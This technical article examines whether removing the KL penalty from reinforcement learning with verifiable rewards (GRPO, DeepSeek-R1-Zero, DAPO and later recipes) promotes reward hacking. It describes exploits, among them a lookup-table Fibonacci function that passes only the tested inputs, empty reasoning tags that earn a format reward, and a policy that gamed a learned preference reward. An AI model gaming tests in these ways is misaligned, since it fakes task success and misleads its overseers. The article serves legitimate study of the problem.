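# Removing the KL penalty in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and its effect on reward hacking

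## What the KL penalty is and why it might restrain reward hacking

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a very large body of mostly human text. The resulting *base model* largely imitates human text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model writes responses to prompts, each response receives a score (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Researchers call the model at this stage the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

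A *KL penalty* is a term in the training objective that penalizes the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the base model or the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning started. Most training from human feedback still includes one, but many recipes for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, weaken or drop it. Those models may therefore find and learn ways of exploiting their reward more easily.

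### A verifier and an exploit

Reasoning models get much of their reward from programs called *verifiers*, which check each response. Training on these rewards is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a paper on the parameters of RLVR-trained models, lists answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests as typical verifiers. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a Python function `fib(n)` that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The verifier runs the function on 0, 1 and 10 and compares the results with 0, 1 and 55. If all three match, the reward is 1; otherwise it is 0.

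Now suppose the policy writes a function that looks up its input in a table containing only the three test cases. The verifier accepts it and returns the full reward, even though the function fails on 7 and every other untested number. This is an *exploit*, a response that the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task. *Reward hacking* means earning reward through exploits instead of doing the task, and the *hack rate* is the share of sampled responses that are exploits.

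Hardly anyone who wanted a Fibonacci function would write that table, so a model that imitates people should rarely write it either. If so, a penalty for diverging from the base model is also, roughly, a penalty for this exploit.

### Measuring the distance

The distance in question is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

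where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

Take a prompt on which the reference policy produces an exploit 1% of the time and the policy produces one 50% of the time. Assume that training has changed only how often exploits occur, and has left the mix within the exploits and within the other responses alone. Then

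$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.96 - 0.34 \approx 1.61 \text{ nats}.$$

If the policy had also settled on one favorite exploit out of many, the figure would be higher.

If the reference policy produced the exploit once in a million responses instead of once in a hundred, the same 50% exploit rate would give a KL divergence of 6.21 nats. The divergence grows only logarithmically as the exploit becomes rarer, so it increases slightly less than fourfold when the exploit is ten thousand times rarer.

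The order of the two distributions also matters. As Lambert explains, the usual penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so it grows large when the policy puts substantial probability where the reference policy puts little. Reversing the order would mostly penalize the policy for giving low probability to responses the reference policy often produces. In the example, the reversed divergence barely distinguishes the two exploits, at 0.64 nats for the one-in-a-hundred exploit and 0.69 for the one-in-a-million exploit.

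### The penalty inside GRPO

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is the algorithm behind many reasoning models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model for mathematics, introduced it, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a widely copied reasoning model, used it for RLVR in this form:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

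Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make $J$ as large as possible. The pieces are:

- $G$, the number of responses that the algorithm samples for the same prompt. They come from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, a copy of the policy from just before the current round of updates.
- $A_i$, the *advantage* of response $i$: its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every response in the group earns the same reward, there is nothing to learn from the comparison.
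- $\rho_i$, the probability of response $i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. Raising $\rho_i$ for responses with positive advantages raises the objective.
- The clip, which stops counting changes in $\rho_i$ beyond a range set by $\varepsilon$.
- $\beta$, the *KL coefficient*, which sets the weight of the KL penalty. At $\beta = 0$ the penalty is gone.

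Dividing by the standard deviation strongly reinforces a rare success, whether it is a correct solution or an exploit such as a lookup table. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question. If 63 fail and one succeeds, the success gets an advantage of about 7.9 and each failure gets about −0.13.

In practice the algorithm estimates the KL term from the sampled responses, using the quantity $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta - \log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta) - 1$ for each. In the 1%-to-50% example this comes to 2.93 for an exploit and 0.30 for any other response, and the average is again 1.61. Most of the charge falls on the exploit. (The original version in *DeepSeekMath* does the calculation for each token, a word or piece of a word, and averages over the response.)

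### Clipping is a different restraint

Clipping and the KL penalty both seem to hold the policy back, but they compare it with different policies. The KL penalty uses $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which in the simplest case stays fixed, while clipping uses $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, which produced the current samples and which the algorithm replaces every round.

GRPO took its clip from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) says the clip removes the incentive to move the probability ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states explicitly that clipping limits this incentive but does not limit the ratio or the KL divergence.

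Even if clipping did work as a hard limit on each round's change, it could only slow the policy's drift, not limit the total over many rounds. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a response could become 20% more probable in each round. At that rate, an exploit would go from 1% to over 50% in 22 rounds, and from one in a million to 50% in 72.

Clipping often has no effect. Lambert points out that many PPO and GRPO runs take only one gradient step per batch of samples. The ratio between the current policy's probabilities and those of the policy that generated the samples is then exactly 1 at the update, so nothing is clipped and the KL penalty is the main restraint left. *DeepSeekMath* used one step per batch. Other recipes take several, and clipping has some effect in those.

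### Why training from human preferences used the penalty

The penalty entered language-model training through work on human preferences, not test suites. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. People compared sample outputs, a second network (the *reward model*) learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then maximized the predicted score. The team took the KL term from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue.

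A reward model learns from text that people have compared, so its scores mean little on very different text. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the KL penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. They also used it to keep outputs varied and to keep stories coherent and on topic, since their human raters were not judging coherence or topic. In a test with an automatic sentiment score as the reward, policies that moved further from the original model scored higher but wrote less natural text.

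*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) later gave the penalty a more principled interpretation as Bayesian inference, in which the reference policy is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward. On this account, the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring outputs.

### What Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured

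*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines how much the penalty helps against a flawed reward model. In its experiment, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment and provided the true score. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of responses labeled by the gold model, then trained policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

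As training went on, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score ran ahead of it. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

with $a$ and $b$ depending on the reward model. This curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$; beyond that point, more optimization makes responses worse. Gao and colleagues put most of the decline down to proxies failing on unfamiliar text. Longer answers might be better throughout the proxy's training data, for instance, and stop being better at lengths that the data never contained. The pattern isn't confined to separate reward models, either: *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences.

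This evidence fits the original case for the penalty, but a direct test gave it less support. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner, much as ending the run early would have, but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores was larger with the penalty, so they switched it off for the rest of the experiments. They warned that the result might be sensitive to training settings. Lambert takes the more favorable view that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL distance, a benefit that Gao and colleagues looked for but did not detect.

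Gao and colleagues' runs were still restrained at $\beta = 0$, because PPO's objective discourages fast movement away from a recent policy. This also slowed the drift from the initial policy. It seemed to produce less over-optimization than the explicit penalty, and they said they did not know why.

### From reward models to verifiers

GRPO inherited the penalty from this line of work. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model with a KL coefficient of 0.04, and described a KL penalty as the standard approach to over-optimization. *DeepSeek-R1* then replaced learned reward models with rules on reasoning tasks, because the learned models had proved vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs. Without a learned reward model to over-optimize, the penalty lost its best-known justification. Lambert lists this among the reasons many developers removed it, along with longer runs and a wish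 to let the policy explore. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) includes the KL term in its statement of the standard objective but sets $\beta = 0$, following DAPO and other recent recipes.

The argument is incomplete because a test suite can pass strange programs that are wrong, even if strange prose doesn't affect an answer checker. People choose tests to catch the mistakes that programmers ordinarily make. Passing three tests is decent evidence that an ordinary attempt at `fib` works, but no evidence that a lookup table does. So a verifier, too, is valid only within some range of outputs, and the penalty might still keep the policy within that range.

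However, the KL penalty also discourages correct but unfamiliar methods. It depends on how improbable a response was under the reference policy, not on the response's quality, so it penalizes a correct method as much as an equally unfamiliar exploit.

### The hypothesis and what it predicts

The claim that removing the penalty encourages reward hacking contains two separate claims, and a given case may support one without the other.

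**Discovery.** Without the penalty, a policy may drift to responses that the base model would almost never produce, and some of these will be exploits. GRPO can only reward what it samples. An exploit with a probability of one in a million turns up in about one group of 64 in every 15,600, so drift would have to make it more common first. This could happen if training rewards some half-measure, such as special handling for one awkward input, and so makes a full lookup table more likely. The main reason for doubt is that reinforcement learning may stay fairly close to home even without a penalty. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal showing that training on a model's own samples favors, among the many policies that solve a task, those close to the starting model. If discovery is what matters:

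- Even large samples from the base model should contain the exploit rarely or never. If a few hundred samples turn it up, drift is not needed to explain how the policy found it.
- Exploits should appear late, after the policy has moved a long way from the reference policy.
- On the same tasks, runs with a penalty should turn up fewer kinds of exploit.

**Reinforcement.** Once an exploit has succeeded, the reward makes it more probable, and at $\beta = 0$ no charge offsets that push as the exploit spreads. With a penalty the charge grows as the exploit becomes more common. Whether it grows enough is another matter: at $\beta = 0.04$, the 6.21 nats for the one-in-a-million exploit cost only 0.25, against a reward of 1 for each success. If reinforcement is what matters:

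- The hack rate should climb faster and further as $\beta$ falls, even when every run samples the exploit from the start.
- The penalty should restrain rare exploits more than common ones. An exploit that the base model already produces 20% of the time can take over completely for 1.61 nats, the price of taking a 1% exploit to 50%.
- A *reference reset*, which replaces the reference policy with the current policy during training, should weaken the restraint, because the exploits learned so far then cost nothing to keep.

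The early-stopping result complicates any test of these predictions. A penalty slows all learning, including learning to solve the task as intended, so a lower hack rate after the same number of training steps may only mean that the penalized run has learned less. Comparing runs at equal task performance, or at equal KL distance from the starting model, gives much better evidence.

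## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: a weak penalty with a moving reference

DeepSeek-R1-Zero prompted much of the later work on RLVR. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, trained it while developing its better-known model DeepSeek-R1 and described both in *DeepSeek-R1*. The training used a KL penalty, although some people take the "Zero" in the name to mean a KL coefficient of zero. The name refers to the absence of supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model usually learns to imitate example answers before reinforcement learning begins.

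Later papers use the word in the same way. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) defines the approach as reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) follows the same definition and includes a KL penalty in its objective. The confusion may come from the replications. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that several of them dropped the penalty.

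### The recipe

The settings appear in the peer-reviewed version of the report, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The policy started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. A short template asked for reasoning first and then an answer, each inside its own tags. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags properly. DeepSeek then ran GRPO with these settings:

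- 32 questions per training step and 16 responses to each, so 512 responses per step.
- 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million responses.
- A KL coefficient of 0.001, one-fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*.
- A reference reset every 400 steps.

To save time, the system sampled 8,192 responses at once and split them into 16 batches, one for each of the next 16 steps. Clipping could therefore have some effect, though it probably constrained training very loosely. Guo and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 10$ for the first round of reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1, which had nearly the same settings. They explain that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high value can make training unstable.

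At $\varepsilon = 10$, the clip does nothing until a probability has grown more than elevenfold since the last sampling round. If a response that exploits the reward became eleven times as probable each round, its probability would go from one in a million to over 50% in six rounds, compared with 72 rounds at 20% growth per round.

### What the penalty measured

At step $t$ the reference policy was

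$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t)} = \pi_{400\lfloor t/400 \rfloor},$$

that is, the policy as it stood at the last multiple of 400. For the first 400 steps, the penalty measured distance from the base model. After that the base model dropped out of the objective altogether. By the last 400 steps, the reference was a policy that had already had 10,000 steps of training. The penalty discouraged the policy from moving fast within each window of 400 steps, but it put no price on how far the policy ended up from the base model.

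Suppose the same one-in-a-million exploit becomes ten times more common in each window until it reaches 50%. As before, assume nothing else about the policy changes.

| End of window | Exploit rate | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
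| 5 | 10% | 0.14 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.51 | 6.21 |
| 7 | 50% | 0 | 6.21 |

With a fixed reference, the KL penalty would apply to the full 6.21 nats for as long as the policy kept the exploit. When the reference is reset, the penalty never applies to more than 0.51 nats, and one window later it is zero. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had 26 windows, easily enough for the six required.

However, the low coefficient matters more than the resets in this example. At $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty for 6.21 nats is about 0.006, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. GRPO's scaling widens the gap, because a single success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about 3.9. Even a fixed reference would hardly have discouraged this exploit.

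Resets also weaken the penalty over time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if the objective is simply reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, and training reaches the best possible policy in every window, then the policy at the end of window $i$ is the one that a fixed reference would give with a coefficient of $\beta/i$. For the 26th window, that coefficient is about 0.00004. DeepSeek's policy surely didn't converge every 400 steps, so this is a limiting case rather than an estimate.

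A KL coefficient of 0.001 is not necessarily equivalent to zero. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training on visual-spatial questions collapsed easily without a KL penalty, and that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The paper suggests that the cause may be specific to those questions.

### Why DeepSeek wanted a loose restraint

Guo and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning mainly because they suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what a model tries, and that less restricted reinforcement learning would produce new ways of reasoning. The same argument applies to the KL penalty, since a base model's reasoning comes largely from human text.

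According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, training a model to produce long chains of thought may take thousands of steps, over which the policy can diverge far from the initial reference. DeepSeek periodically updated the reference to balance exploration against training stability. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), by another team, gives a more mechanical reason for resetting the reference: as training goes on, the KL term can come to dominate the loss, and the policy stops improving.

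The supplement also describes a problem with the older way of applying the penalty, in which PPO subtracts it from the reward at every token, so the total penalty grows with the length of the response. At an average of 0.05 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens accumulates 50 nats and one of 10,000 tokens 500. This may discourage the long responses that reasoning models need. GRPO avoids the problem by putting the divergence directly into the loss.

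DeepSeek had reset the reference before, but for a different reason. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* replaced the reference whenever it retrained the reward model on fresh samples from the policy. That makes sense if the penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is valid, because retraining moves the valid range along with the policy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used fixed verifiers instead of a reward model, so resetting the reference did not make them more reliable on the policy's new outputs.

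DeepSeek's published runs can't separate the effects of the weak penalty from those of the moving reference. The lab also trained a smaller Zero model from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it used the same coefficient and reset schedule. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes later work in which the lab varied the strength of the penalty by domain.

### What the training produced

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. (An earlier version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%.) On the hardest problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

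The model's writing also changed. Words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Drift may not fully explain this increase, because at step 8,200 the team also doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and responses became much longer. The discovery hypothesis predicts that exploits would emerge in a similar way, although the behavior here was harmless and possibly useful.

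The later results don't make clear whether human reasoning patterns hold a model back, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 differ in so much of their training. For DeepSeek-R1, the team went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. That version scored only 59.0% on AIME, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and after further fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning the final model reached 79.8%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, however, DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored higher, with 88.1% to DeepSeek-R1's 78.8%.

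### Mixed languages and a reward against them

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. Guo and colleagues attribute the mixing to the base model, which was trained on text in several languages, mainly those two. The reward depended only on the final answer and the tags, so switching languages didn't lower it, and the weak KL penalty evidently didn't prevent the switching.

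This language mixing is drift rather than reward hacking, because an answer can still be correct when the reasoning behind it uses two languages. Reinforcement learning from a base model also does not always make reasoning unreadable. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied it to a trillion-parameter model, which began to divide its reasoning into numbered steps without being told to. The paper describes the results as highly readable, although it used a language model as the judge when comparing them with other models' results.

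Fine-tuning on readable examples did not fully solve the problem for DeepSeek-R1. Languages still mixed during the reinforcement learning that followed, especially when the prompts came in more than one language. The team therefore added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

The count covers only the chain of thought. If 900 of its 1,000 words are in the target language, the response gets a reward of 0.9 on top of its other rewards.

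To measure how the extra reward affected performance, the team trained a model with 7 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. Language consistency declined steadily over training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same in the two runs, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. The effect on scores was therefore small, but it may differ in a model nearly a hundred times larger.

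The language reward is also much more selective than a KL penalty. It leaves the policy free to find an unfamiliar method, as long as it writes the method out in one language. But somebody has to notice the unwanted drift first and find a way to measure it. Mixed languages are easy to notice, while a lookup table in a long program may be hard to spot.

### The reward hacking that DeepSeek reported

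The supplement does document reward hacking, but in the training of DeepSeek-R1 with a learned reward model for helpfulness. The team trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses randomized, and the team kept only pairs with a clear preference. It also made sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favor long answers.

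The policy still exploited weaknesses in the preference reward. As training continued, its reward rose while its performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming-competition site, fell. Gao and colleagues had seen a similar divergence between proxy and gold scores. DeepSeek responded with a form of early stopping, using the preference reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. That stage kept most of the earlier settings, presumably including the KL coefficient of 0.001. If so, a weak KL penalty did not prevent the hacking.

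This episode supports DeepSeek's decision not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks. It doesn't show how often the policy exploited the rule-based rewards used instead. Guo and colleagues regard those rewards as reliable, and there are good reasons to think they mostly were. The competition programming problems used hidden test cases, which make a lookup table much harder to write. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. The large gains on AIME and other benchmarks can't have come from memorizing the answers to training questions.

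But a model can score well on benchmarks and still have done some reward hacking during training. About a quarter of the reasoning prompts were multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a blind guess would earn the accuracy reward 12.5% to 25% of the time. Guessing is arguably an exploit, and it requires no drift. The training data also included 8,000 bug-fixing problems with unit tests, which a program might pass without properly fixing the bug. The rate of hacking on these tasks would be much better evidence of reward hacking than a benchmark score.

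Simple rules can fail. In the visual-spatial experiments, the policy sometimes earned the format reward with an empty pair of reasoning tags followed by an answer. The researchers added a reward for length, and some responses then gained length by repeating empty tags. An empty pair of tags is about the shortest way to satisfy the rule, and a policy could easily produce one by accident early in training, so neither trick seems to have required a long search far from the base model.

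## DAPO and later recipes: the penalty removed, kept or varied by domain

The next widely copied recipe, *DAPO*, dropped the KL penalty. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed it at ByteDance and Tsinghua University as a version of GRPO, and published the code and training data.

Yu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO and reached 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reached 47% with its smaller Zero model, trained from the same base model. The team suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out important details, and worked out their own replacements. With these, they reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had needed.

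### Why DAPO dropped the penalty

In training from human feedback, developers want to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from the initial model. Yu and colleagues considered this restriction unnecessary for training a model to write long chains of thought, because such a model can end up far from where it started.

The total distance from the base model indicates very little about whether the policy is hacking its reward, so it might seem a poor thing to penalize. In the earlier example, a response of 10,000 tokens accumulated 500 nats, most of which could come from harmless changes of style, such as writing "wait" more often. If the policy always produced an exploit that the reference policy produces once in a million responses, this would add only about 14 nats.

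But the argument shows only that a reasoning model has to move away from the reference model, not that every policy it might learn is safe. The recipe relies on the verifier for safety. Yu and colleagues note that learned reward models usually suffer from reward hacking, so they use a rule that gives 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the correct one and −1 if not. That works well for mathematics, but a test suite can still accept a strange program such as the lookup table.

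### Clip-Higher loosens another limit

DAPO also relaxed GRPO's clip, with a change called *Clip-Higher*, to counter the *entropy collapse* that Yu and colleagues saw in their early runs. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When it collapses, the responses to a prompt become nearly identical, so GRPO has little to compare.

They traced part of the problem to the upper side of the clip. With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which is no ceiling at all. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a ceiling of 0.012. The clip therefore holds back unlikely tokens and hardly touches likely ones. DAPO gives the two sides of the range separate settings:

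$$\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2,\quad \varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.28.$$

The unlikely token can now rise to 0.0128 before the clip removes the incentive to raise it further. The lower clip range stays at 0.2, because loosening it would let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero. With the change, entropy stayed higher and responses were more varied.

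The small difference between 0.012 and 0.0128 compounds. If an exploit depends on one unlikely token, and that token's probability rises by the maximum every round, it goes from 1% to over 50% in 16 rounds with the higher limit, instead of 22 with the lower one. From one in a million, it takes 54 rounds instead of 72. The clip has some effect in DAPO because DAPO takes 16 gradient steps on each set of samples.

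Clip-Higher makes it easier to reinforce rare choices, whether they are insights or exploits. DAPO's clip is still far stricter than DeepSeek's, which uses an $\varepsilon$ of 10, but DAPO has no KL penalty.

### Rewriting problems to have integer answers

DAPO's training set, DAPO-Math-17K, has about 17,000 mathematics problems, each with an integer answer. Competition answers can be fractions, radicals or formulas, and rules that recognize every correct form are hard to write. Yu and colleagues selected problems with integer answers and had a language model rewrite others so that their answers were integers too.

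In one example, the original problem is to find the smallest possible value of $x$, which is $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$. The rewritten problem gives the answer's form as $k - m\sqrt{n}$, and the task is to find $k + m + n$, which is 19.

The stated purpose of converting answers to integers was to reduce parsing errors, but it probably also prevents some reward hacking. When the verifier only compares two integers, the policy can't earn reward with an odd expression that the parser misreads. However, a wrong answer can have the same sum as the correct one. A policy that wrongly arrives at $12 - \sqrt{6}$ still gets $12 + 1 + 6 = 19$ and earns the full reward. Small integers are also easier to guess than radicals.

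DAPO's verifier is hard to exploit by unusual means. DAPO's success without a KL penalty is therefore weak evidence about removing the penalty in coding tasks, where test suites leave far more room for exploits.

### The ablation from 30 to 50 points

Yu and colleagues report how accuracy rose as they added each change on top of the previous ones:

| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
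| + Overlong filtering: ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + Clip-Higher | 38% |
| + Soft overlong punishment: deduct reward as a response nears the limit | 41% |
| + Token-level loss: weight all tokens equally, so long responses count for more | 42% |
| + Dynamic sampling: replace prompts on which all responses succeed or all fail | 50% |

None of these rows isolates the effect of the KL penalty, and Yu and colleagues don't state the KL coefficient of the plain GRPO run. Either all six versions trained without a penalty, or it was removed at the same time as one of the other changes, so the table gives no reason to credit any of the 20 points to removing it. DeepSeek's 47% on the same base model, with a coefficient of 0.001 and reference resets, suggests that a weak penalty lowers the score by a few points at most.

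Dynamic sampling, which produced DAPO's biggest single gain, could also affect reward hacking. DAPO discards groups in which every response fails and samples other prompts until the batch is full. Batches then contain more of the rare successes that GRPO reinforces most strongly. If some of those successes are exploits, the policy will presumably learn the exploits faster.

The ablation reports only accuracy on AIME, so it could not have revealed exploits on the training problems. Yu and colleagues noticed that the final training reward often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out problems. They interpret this as overfitting, which seems likely with 17,000 fixed problems, but reward hacking would produce much the same curves.

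The DAPO paper also reports that checking and backtracking were almost absent early in training and became distinct later, which it describes as the emergence of new modes of reasoning. If so, this would give some support to the discovery hypothesis, since a policy that finds new ways to reason could also find new ways to cheat. However, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* sampled answers from several base models before any reinforcement learning and found self-reflection in nearly all of them. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, already wrote "Aha!" and "wait" in some answers. Training may therefore have made a rare existing behavior more common.

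### Eight recipes compared

Summaries of common practice disagree about whether developers still use the penalty. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that most papers include one. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists DAPO and five other recipes that omit it and two that keep it. The recipes' own reports are a better guide. Three of them have not come up yet:

- Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO instead of GRPO, at the Chinese AI company StepFun and Tsinghua University.
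- *Magistral* (2025) describes the first reasoning models from Mistral, a French AI company.
- *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) covers a family of models, Skywork-OR1, that began as distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, meaning smaller models fine-tuned on its outputs.

| Recipe | KL coefficient | Stated reason | Evidence offered on the KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, by Yu and colleagues | 0 | Long reasoning takes the policy far from its start anyway | None |
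| Dr. GRPO, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* | 0 | Rule-based verifiers stay valid as the policy moves; saves memory and computation | Cites Open-Reasoner-Zero |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, by Hu and colleagues | 0 | Better and more stable results, less computation, less tuning | Runs with and without KL terms; those without did best |
| *Magistral* | 0 | The policy diverges regardless; a reference copy costs too much | None given with the reason |
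| Skywork-OR1, in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | 0 | The penalty held back later stages of training | 0.001 against 0 in the second stage; 0 did better |
| NVIDIA's 1.5B model, in *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001, with reference resets | Keeps outputs varied and training stable | 0.0001 against 0; the penalty reduced entropy collapse |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 0.0001 up to 14B parameters, 0.001 above | Follows DeepSeek's recipe | None given with the settings |
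| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varies by domain; weak or zero for mathematics | Different domains do best with different strengths | Practical experience, without figures |

NVIDIA's recipe is closely related to ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning). According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, ProRL also combines a KL penalty with reference resets.

Several of the reasons in the table concern computation and tuning rather than how a policy behaves. Computing the penalty requires keeping a second model in memory and running it on every response. This takes substantial memory and compute when the model is large and the responses are long, and Mistral found the overhead unjustified. Hu and colleagues add that each extra term brings another setting to tune. These are sensible reasons to drop a term that seems to do little, but a developer could accept them without ever checking whether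 the penalty prevents exploits.

### Whether the penalty holds the policy back

Mistral and Skywork both removed the KL penalty, but their reports give contradictory reasons. Mistral removed it because the policy diverges substantially with or without it, while Skywork removed it because it kept the policy too close to the reference model.

Skywork's test is the cleaner evidence. The team trained a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and the starting model as the reference. It then ran a second stage twice from the resulting checkpoint, once with the same coefficient and once with no penalty. In the run with the penalty, the KL divergence fell quickly toward zero, so the policy was losing its changes from the first stage. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 improved little after that. It isn't clear why the same coefficient let the policy move away from the reference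 in the first stage but pulled it back in the second.

Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL term in the loss, with one in the reward, and with neither. Training with neither gave the best average accuracy over three benchmarks and the longest responses. A second comparison, on a fine-tuned Llama model, also favored omitting the KL loss. Their main runs had almost no explicit restraint on the policy, because they took only one policy gradient step per set of samples, which leaves the clip with no effect, but training was still stable. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, about a point above DeepSeek's model from the same base, after a tenth of the training steps.

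NVIDIA came to the opposite conclusion and kept the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* suggests that the case for removing it applies mainly to base models, which must change a lot to reason well. NVIDIA started from a distilled model that already wrote coherent chains of thought, so staying near it made more sense. But Skywork also started from a distilled model, so the type of starting model alone doesn't explain why the two disagreed.

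The other differences are the likelier explanation. NVIDIA's coefficient was a tenth of Skywork's, and NVIDIA replaced the reference model whenever progress stalled, so the policy never moved far from its reference. NVIDIA also judged its test by entropy, while Skywork used accuracy. Both reports agree that a fixed reference hinders training in a long run. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) separately compared coefficients and found that 0.0001 gave better results than 0.001.

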